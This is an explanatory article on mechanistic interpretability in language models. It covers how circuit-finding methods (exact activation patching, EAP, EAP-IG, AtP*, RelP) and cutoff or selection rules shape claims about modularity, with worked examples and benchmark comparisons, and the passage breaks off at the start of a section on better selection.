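# How cutoffs, attribution methods and ablation choices shape claims that language models are modular

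## What a circuit is and what it means to call a model modular

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. If different behaviours have different circuits, the model looks modular, meaning that its parts seem to have separate functions. An engineer could then hope to repair one part without affecting the others.

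Studies have reached different conclusions about whether language models are modular. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models and concluded that language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning rely on largely distinct sets of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) built circuits from components larger than neurons and found that switching off a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy about as much as switching off another task's circuit. Both studies followed the same general procedure, which has many settings.

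### The model as a graph

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The models discussed here are transformers, and circuit research mostly relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that at first represents only that token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

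Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head moves information between tokens: it takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The position where the model has to produce a verb can in this way receive the fact that the subject, a few words back, was plural. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on one token position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which outputs a single number, and the block's output is a weighted sum of those numbers. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, the final state of the stream is

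$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output}) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output}),$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector. Since everything enters by addition, the input of any component contains the output of every earlier component, including those many layers back. That gives the graph. A node is a component such as an attention head, MLP block or neuron, and an edge is the route by which one node's output enters another's input.

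GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that most circuit studies have used, has 12 layers, each with one MLP block and 12 heads, for 144 heads in total. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. This matches a count in which each head has a separate query, key and value input, a division also used in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). The query and key together determine which tokens the head draws on, and the value determines what it takes from them. On this count, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output. If the three inputs are counted as one, the model has 11,611 edges. The choice of unit matters even more. The five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and between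 229,376 and 350,208 if they are neurons.

### Three tasks and their input pairs

Circuit researchers mostly study narrow behaviours with a clear right answer, and they often use the same three tasks. Each task has pairs of nearly identical prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that call for different answers.

The most studied task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences about two people. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3%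 of the time. One common corruption changes the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. The metric is the total probability on endings above 32 minus the total on the others, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. In the corrupted input the war starts in 1701, so a model that computes "greater than the start year" would no longer suppress the endings from 02 to 32.

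In subject-verb agreement, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" by "is". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't.

These pairs make activation patching possible. In the agreement task, researchers run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the output of every node. They then run it on the clean sentence, but replace one node's output with its saved value and let the rest of the computation continue from there. If the metric falls from 0.8 to 0.3, patching that node had an effect of 0.5. To patch an edge, they give the saved value to only one receiving node, while all the others get the original.

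Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching picks up the difference between the two prompts. Both cabinet sentences are in English and break off where a verb is due. A component that responds only to these shared features has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. A circuit found with this pair is therefore a circuit for the subject's number, given everything the two sentences share.

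### From scores to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow behind several early circuit studies, and most later studies use variations of it. Researchers first choose a graph of model components (heads and MLP blocks, or neurons), a set of input pairs and an output metric. They then give every node or edge an attribution score, which estimates how much it matters to the behaviour. They can compute these scores directly by patching components one at a time, or estimate them all at once with gradient methods. Next, they apply a cutoff, a rule for which components to include in the circuit, such as those with the top 1% of scores or all those above a threshold.

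Researchers test a circuit by replacing every activation outside it with a baseline, which may be zero, an average, or the value from a corrupted input. If the metric stays close to that of the full model, the circuit is faithful.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which scores edges and removes them as it goes. It works backwards from the output and permanently deletes any edge whose removal shifts the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. In a 2024 paper, Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. These targets are sensible, but no property of GPT-2 determines them.

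### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls a model modular on the strength of such a result may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is *sufficiency*, meaning that a small subgraph is enough for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all but 26 attention heads with averages and kept 87% of the IOI logit difference. This subgraph is small only in its number of attention heads. The researchers left every MLP block running, and knocking out all the MLP blocks after the first layer made the task impossible.

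*Necessity* is the claim that the behaviour needs that subgraph. Testing it takes a separate experiment, which corrupts the circuit and leaves the rest of the model clean. The 2023 Greater-Than study ran both experiments. The circuit alone kept 89.5% of the model's performance, and with the circuit corrupted the probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning GPT-2 favoured wrong years. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

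An engineer who wants to edit one behaviour cares most about *specificity*, the claim that other behaviours do not need the subgraph. Han and colleagues use "modular" in this sense. They ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured accuracy on the other 45. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. This shows separation between broad domains, but two arithmetic tasks may still depend on many of the same neurons.

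Finally, there is *uniqueness*, meaning that no different subgraph would do as well. People who speak of "the" circuit for a task tend to assume it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for counterexamples by penalizing the reuse of edges from an earlier search. They found two IOI subgraphs in GPT-2 small, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges. Each subgraph picked the right name in every test case. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every possibility and found 85 circuits that each perfectly computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

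### A network with three nodes

Sufficiency can hold while the other three claims fail, as in a hypothetical network with nodes P, Q and R. Each node outputs 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. The network has two behaviours, picking a verb and picking a pronoun. The verb score is max(P, Q), where 1 means "are" and 0 means "is". The pronoun score is min(P, R), where 1 means "they" and 0 means "it". The clean sentence has a plural subject and the corrupted sentence has a singular one, so ablating a node means setting it to 0.

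| Nodes left clean | Nodes ablated | Verb score | Pronoun score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | none | 1 | 1 |
| P | Q, R | 1 | 0 |
| Q, R | P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | P, R | 1 | 0 |
| P, R | Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | P, Q | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher reports {P} as the circuit for verbs. Ablating Q and R leaves the verb score at 1, the same as in the full network, so {P} is sufficient and perfectly faithful. But ablating only P also leaves the verb score at 1, so P isn't necessary for verbs. The same ablation makes the network fail on the pronoun, so P is necessary for a different behaviour. {Q}, which shares no components with {P}, produces the verb equally well.

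The scores for this network also depend on the direction of patching. Patching corrupted values into either P or Q alone in the clean run leaves the verb score unchanged, so both nodes get a score of zero and any positive threshold returns an empty circuit. Patching clean values into either one in the corrupted run restores the verb, so both get the top score. The pattern is reversed for the pronoun, where corrupting either P or R breaks it and restoring only one of them has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with OR and AND gates, and add that circuit studies typically test only whether a set of components is sufficient.

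Real models contain such redundancy. Besides the backup heads in IOI, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports both OR and AND arrangements among the components that ACDC finds for that task. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took groups of 12 neurons in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Patching the whole group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was rarer when the model was confident of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

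### Overlap, consistency and specificity as numbers

Three measures turn these claims into figures that one can compare across studies. The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of components they share, divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap score runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For Chen and colleagues' two IOI subgraphs, it is 96 / 2,351, or about 0.041.

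Consistency is the degree to which the same components recur across examples of one task. Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples. They then collect the components that appear in at least a share $P$ of these circuits into a set $S_P$, and compute

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If three examples give the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, only a appears in at least half of them, so Reuse@50% is one half.

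Specificity is the degree to which ablating a task's circuit harms performance on that task more than on others. Li and Subramani hold the task fixed and vary the circuit. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit, their specificity gap for A is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over all other tasks B. A gap near zero means that ablating other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy on A about as much, on average, as ablating A's own circuit.

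The three-node network shows how much these numbers can depend on which circuit a search returns. The pronoun circuit is {P, R}, and {P} and {Q} are both perfectly faithful circuits for verbs. If the search returns {P}, the verb and pronoun circuits have a Jaccard overlap of one half. Ablating {P} destroys the pronoun behaviour just as ablating {P, R} does, so the pronoun's specificity gap is 0. If the search returns {Q}, the overlap is 0 and the gap is 1, the largest possible. A researcher with the first result would say that the two behaviours share machinery, while one with the second would call the same network modular.

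### Finding or procedure

Some of a circuit study's results follow directly from its settings. A top-1% cutoff returns 1% of the nodes in any network, even an untrained one, so we learn nothing about the model from the circuit's size. Whether those particular nodes can reproduce the behaviour does depend on the model, but also on the chosen inputs, metric and baseline. These choices vary a lot in practice. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They concluded that faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

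A claim of sufficiency, necessity, specificity or uniqueness may reflect the analysis procedure rather than the model. Researchers can test this by changing a setting that the model doesn't determine, rerunning the analysis, and checking whether the claim still holds.

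## How connections are scored: patching and its gradient approximations

The first choice in a circuit study is how to calculate attribution scores. Patching every edge directly is slow. Gradient estimates are faster but can be very inaccurate, and some of the fast methods measure something other than the effect of patching one edge. The choice affects claims about modularity because, when two components do the same job, the scoring method determines whether the circuit contains both, one or neither.

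### Exact patching

Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$. On the clean prompt $s$, $u$ outputs the vector $z_u$, and on the corrupted prompt it outputs $z'_u$. The input to $v$, here called $x_v$, is a sum that includes $z_u$, so patching the edge means swapping one term of that sum. The exact score is the resulting change in the metric $M$:

$$I(u,v) = M(s \mid x_v \leftarrow x_v - z_u + z'_u) - M(s).$$

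Researchers average this over many prompt pairs. A negative score means the edge supports the behaviour, and a positive score means it works against the behaviour.

Patching every edge is slow because each edge needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from prompt to output) for every prompt pair. With GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 pairs, that makes over 32 million passes. Larger models require many more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating a neuron at each token position as a separate node. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, left out any method that took more than a week to run. Among the ordinary language models they tested, they report exact edge-patching results only for GPT-2 small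 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

### One gradient for every edge

Attribution patching, a shortcut that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, replaces all these runs with one gradient. The gradient of the metric at $x_v$ gives the rate at which the metric changes when $x_v$ changes slightly. If the metric kept changing at that rate all the way to the corrupted value, multiplying the rate by the size of the swap would give the effect of patching. Applied to edges, this is edge attribution patching, or EAP:

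$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_{x_v} M(s).$$

With vectors of length two, a swap of (−2, 1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1) give a score of −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. (Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss equal to $-M$, which reverses every sign.)

EAP runs one forward pass on each prompt to get all the node outputs, and one backward pass on the clean prompt to get the gradient at every node's input. Scoring each edge then takes only one dot product. However, EAP uses only the slope at the clean input and assumes that the metric changes linearly from there to the corrupted input.

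### When the slope is flat

Suppose the metric is min(*z*, 1), where *z* is the value that travels along an edge. On the clean prompt *z* is 2, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Exact patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the edge's score is −1. But the metric is flat at *z* = 2, so its gradient there is 0 and EAP gives a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, even though the edge carries the whole behaviour.

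Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG to deal with this problem. They borrowed integrated gradients, a technique for working out which parts of an input a network relies on, and averaged the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. There is no sentence halfway between "The key on the cabinet" and "The keys on the cabinet", but each token enters the model as a vector (its embedding), and vectors can take intermediate values. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score with $m$ steps is

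$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

With one step, this is EAP. With five steps, and assuming that *z* rises evenly along the path, the gradients at *z* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. The remaining error comes from the coarse steps. With 51 steps, the score would be −0.98.

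Hanna and colleagues also chose five steps. They tried values from 2 to 50 on three tasks and found that two steps gave an unfaithful Greater-Than circuit, while three or more all gave similar results. This is surprisingly few, since the inventors of integrated gradients recommend 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues suggest that clean and corrupted prompts lie close together, or that finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate estimate of the integral.

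They also tested a cruder method, which averages two gradients, one at the clean prompt and one at the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. In the saturation example, the cruder method gives the exact answer, −2 × 0.5 = −1, but only because the function happens to bend halfway along the path. If the clean value were 4 instead of 2, exact patching would still give −1, but averaging the two gradients would give −2.

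Intermediate points also let EAP-IG work with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some researchers use to measure the effect of patching. It measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. At the clean input the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because most of its gradients come from blended inputs.

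### Two paths for the integral

Papers use the name EAP-IG for two procedures. Hanna and colleagues interpolate the input embeddings and let the model compute everything else, so all nodes move from their corrupted towards their clean values together. Samuel Marks and colleagues interpolate activations. They keep the prompt clean and set a node's own output to points between its corrupted and clean values. For a single node $n$ with corrupted value $n'$, that gives

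$$(n' - n)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{n} M\!\left(s \mid n \leftarrow n' + \tfrac{k}{m}(n - n')\right).$$

Changing an early layer also changes the layers after it, so the second procedure has to treat each layer separately. The compute it needs grows with the number of steps times the number of layers, whereas the compute for the first procedure depends only on the number of steps.

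The choice of path doesn't affect the saturation example, but it matters when two components are redundant. Let the metric be min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* arrive along different edges and are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. As with P and Q in the three-node network, patching either one alone leaves the metric at 1, so each has an exact score of 0, but patching both lowers the metric to 0.

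Along the input path, *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is 1 in the first half of the path, where their sum is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and each edge gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to −1, which is the effect of patching both edges at once.

Extra steps would not bring these scores closer to 0. Input-path EAP-IG approximates the effect of patching an edge when that edge acts alone, but when edges can compensate for each other, it measures each one's share of their joint effect. If *a* and *b* come from different layers, the activation path varies *a* while holding *b* at 1. The slope is zero throughout, so the score is 0, which matches exact patching. If they come from the same layer, the usual implementation moves them together, and the activation path also gives −0.5.

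In the opposite arrangement, the metric requires both inputs, as the pronoun score does in that network. For example, if the metric is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), exact patching gives each edge a score of −1.

| Metric | Clean and corrupted values | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG on inputs, five steps | EAP-IG on inputs, full integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(*z*, 1) | 2 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
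| min(1, *a* + *b*), each edge | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), each edge | 1 and 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

With the full integral, input-path EAP-IG gives the same score of −0.5 to an edge that has a perfect backup and to an edge that is essential to the model's behaviour. Exact patching separates these cases completely, but it would leave both the backed-up edge and its backup out of the circuit, and the circuit would then fail. The EAP-IG score is therefore more useful for finding a subgraph that is sufficient for the behaviour, but it is misleading about whether deleting one edge would do any harm.

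### How faithful the resulting circuits are

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small by building circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges from each set of scores. Besides IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, they used three other tasks:

- gender bias, where the model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she"
- naming the country after a prompt like "Tirana, the capital of"
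- hypernymy, or naming a category, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems"

They then corrupted everything outside the circuit and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts.

| Task | What they found |
|---|---|
| IOI | Exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Exact patching did better up to 500 edges, but all methods eventually passed 0.8 |
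| Greater-Than | EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital to country | EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful and EAP only about half |

EAP failed on the agreement task because of a few bad scores. It scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, although the task requires that edge. It also selected many attention heads without selecting any edge that leads into them. Such heads receive only corrupted input, so the researchers removed them before testing. At 100 and 200 edges, this pruning removed EAP's entire circuit.

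On IOI, the gap between exact patching and EAP-IG disappeared when Hanna and colleagues scored edges by KL divergence instead of the logit difference. On hypernymy, neither version of exact patching did as well as EAP-IG with KL divergence. They were cautious about this result because a circuit can score well by leaving out heads that normally lower the model's performance. In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed. The tests on these models used only 100 examples per task and left out exact patching, which took too much compute.

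Hanna and colleagues then examined whether EAP-IG does better because it estimates patching effects more accurately, and found mixed evidence. Its scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than EAP's. But its average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and over the full list of edges, EAP's ranking was closer to that of exact patching. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. They conclude that EAP-IG gets the few critical edges right. The redundancy example suggests another reason, which they did not test. A method can build a better circuit because its scores differ from those of single-edge patching.

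Earlier work judged EAP by how well its circuits matched those that researchers had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit was 0% faithful. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful. The hand-found IOI circuit is a list of attention heads, so a search can recover nearly all of it and still miss connections through the MLP blocks that the task depends on. High overlap with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that a scoring method works.

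### Correcting the gradient: AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues looked for cases where the gradient fails, in order to estimate exact patching more accurately. They worked with nodes, for which attribution patching (AtP) uses the gradient at the node's own output, and found two common ways that AtP misses important nodes.

Gradient approximations can fail when attention is saturated. An attention head compares its query with the key of each earlier token and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens, with match scores of 10 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.99995, where small changes in the scores have almost no effect. If the corrupted query makes both scores 0, that weight falls to 0.5. The gradient approximation gives a fall of about 0.0005, roughly a thousandth of the real one.

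Their correction is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. If $A$ is the head's list of weights on the clean prompt and $A'$ is the list after swapping in the corrupted query, the new estimate for the query is

$$(A' - A)^\top \, \nabla_{A} M(s).$$

They do the same for keys, and the whole correction costs less than two forward passes.

The other failure is cancellation. A node can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, which breaks up the cancellation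 whenever the indirect effect runs through the missing layer. They call this GradDrop. For a model with $L$ layers, it combines the estimates $\hat{I}_\ell$ from the separate passes as

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\right|.$$

AtP\* is AtP with both corrections. On Pythia-12B, with a prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the attention correction, while GradDrop recovered several important neurons that AtP had ranked far too low. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because a node's effects rarely cancel on all of them. They recommend full AtP\* for a single prompt pair, the attention correction alone for attention nodes over many prompts, and plain AtP for neurons over many prompts.

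They also recommend treating any such ranking as a shortlist. A researcher can patch the top nodes exactly to remove false positives, then patch random groups of the remaining nodes to bound how large an effect the ranking could have missed. All of this brings the scores closer to those from exact patching, but they then share its weakness. In the redundancy example, exact patching gives 0 for each edge, so a perfect estimate would also be 0.

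### Replacing the gradient: RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the form of attribution patching and changes the slope. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit for an output backwards through a network while trying to keep the total constant. They replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$\text{RelP}(n) = (n' - n)^\top \rho_n.$$

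To compute $\rho$, Jafari and colleagues run an ordinary backward pass but treat certain parts of the model as constants. In the normalisation steps, they freeze the number the model divides by. Where a layer multiplies two signals together, they halve the credit so that it doesn't count twice. Some versions of RelP also freeze the attention weights, but they did not do this in their experiments. Like EAP, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

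RelP's rule for neurons can be more or less accurate than attribution patching, depending on the corrupted value. Many recent models pass values through a function called SiLU, which is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. RelP freezes $\sigma(x)$ at its clean value and uses it as the slope. Suppose the clean value is *x* = −1.278, where SiLU reaches its lowest point, −0.278, and its gradient is 0. If the corrupted value is 0, the output rises by 0.278. Attribution patching gives 0, while RelP gives the correct answer, 1.278 × 0.218 = 0.278. If the corrupted value is −3, the output rises by 0.136, but RelP gives −0.375, which has the wrong sign. RelP is exact in the first case because its slope is that of the line from the clean point to the origin, but it uses the same slope for every corrupted value.

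RelP often approximates exact patching well. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with exact patching was 0.956, while attribution patching's was 0.006. For attention outputs, RelP's gains were mostly small, and in GPT-2 small attribution patching did slightly better (0.979 against 0.962). Both methods did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62.

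The costs of all these methods for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, are roughly as follows.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, five steps | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG on activations, five steps | 60 | 60 |
| AtP\* (nodes) | under 4 | 13 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |

### Which method does best

The broadest comparison is MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on four tasks. One of their scores measures how much the behaviour of circuits of many sizes differs from the full model's, where 0 is best.

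| Scoring method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
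| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG on inputs as the best method on average. Its lead on this score is narrow, with a mean of 0.068 over all eleven combinations of model and task, against 0.075 for plain EAP and 0.095 for EAP-IG on activations. The lead is wider on the benchmark's other score, which is higher for circuits that perform the task strongly. For IOI in the Qwen model, EAP-IG on inputs scored 1.63 and plain EAP scored 0.26.

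Exact patching did poorly in the Qwen model, even though the other methods in the table began as approximations to it. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods in a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit, measuring how often each method ranks an edge from the true circuit above one from outside it. EAP-IG on activations did so 81% of the time, EAP 73% and exact patching 28%, which is worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and it tests each edge on its own, which may be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once. Redundant edges are the clearest example of the second problem. But a method that learns which edges to remove by removing many of them together didn't come top either, so testing edges separately can't fully explain the results.

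Combining scores helps somewhat. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a learned pruning method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it reached 2.43 on the task-performance score, compared with about 1.9 for EAP-IG on inputs. Another team kept only edges whose EAP-IG scores had the same sign across resamples of the data, and matched or beat the single methods in most of the cases it entered.

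*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on activations, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP gave better circuits in almost all settings with a tenth of the backward passes, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. The paper also found RelP to be the best attribution method on MIB.

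Narrower tests in 2026 gave mixed results for EAP-IG. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, EAP-IG scored 1.00 and EAP 0.89 on a patching test of IOI neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, though these circuits kept 70% of the neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, in models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At the same circuit size, the EAP-IG circuits reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits reached 79–99%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to match ACDC. This may be partly because some edges are interchangeable. Once ACDC has removed one of two such edges, the other becomes necessary, so ACDC keeps one edge where EAP-IG gives both high scores.

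Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, score components without using corrupted prompts. They compute gradients for the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, look for the few directions that these gradients share, and score each attention head or MLP weight matrix by how much it contributes to them. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the results were comparable to those of EAP-type methods or better. They judged a ranking by how quickly the behaviour broke down as they corrupted the top components. This tests whether those components are necessary, whereas MIB keeps the circuit and corrupts the rest, so a method could do well on one test and badly on the other.

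Even methods with similar results may give high scores to different components. Li and Subramani found only a weak correlation, 0.36 on average, between the scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave to the same components. But *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for a grammatical behaviour in Pythia-1B, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both lists. Agreement at the top may not extend further down the rankings. The same paper compares two versions of RelP that divide credit differently between earlier and later neurons. They shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024.

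## How a cutoff turns scores into a small circuit

After scoring a model's edges with an attribution method, researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to include in the circuit. Some rules keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, and others remove edges until performance falls too far. The rule affects which edges the circuit contains and determines whether the circuit's small size is evidence about the model.

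### Three circuits from the same scores

Take a hypothetical network in which the input feeds three nodes, A, B and C, and each of these feeds the output. A gradient method gives the six edges the scores below. A positive score here means that the edge supports the behaviour. This is the usual convention in work on selection, and the reverse of the patching formula given earlier. (Exact patching would give both edges of a path the same score, but gradient estimates can differ.)

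| Node | Edge from the input | Edge to the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Suppose the circuit may have four edges. After selection, researchers remove dead ends, meaning nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edge.

| Selection rule | Edges selected | What remains without dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Highest absolute scores | A to output, input to B, both edges of C | The path through C |
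| Highest positive scores | Both edges of A, both edges of B | The paths through A and B |
| Greedy search from the output | Both edges of A, both edges of C | The paths through A and C |

Selecting edges by absolute score leaves only the path that works against the behaviour. Greedy search avoids this. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Here it adds A → output, C → output, input → C and input → A, in that order.

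Hanna and colleagues used greedy search because it gave more faithful circuits than taking the top edges by absolute score. Greedy search guarantees that every selected node leads to the output, but not that every node has an input. With a limit of two edges, it would select the edges from A and C to the output, and both would be dead ends. Dead ends also occur in real models. When Hanna and colleagues selected 1,000 edges with each scoring method on subject-verb agreement, removing dead ends left 807 for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

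Whether components are selected by signed or absolute score matters just as much. Some attention heads in the IOI circuit lower the logit of the correct name. Selecting by positive score discards them, and the resulting circuit can perform the task more strongly than the full model. Hanna and colleagues kept edges with large negative scores because they wanted to describe the model, not improve on it. The MIB benchmark selects by absolute score when it measures how closely circuits match the full model, and by signed score when it measures how strongly they perform the task. On the task-performance measure, circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1. Circuits selected by signed score get about 2.5 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so they perform the task much more strongly than the model does.

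### Attempts at better selection

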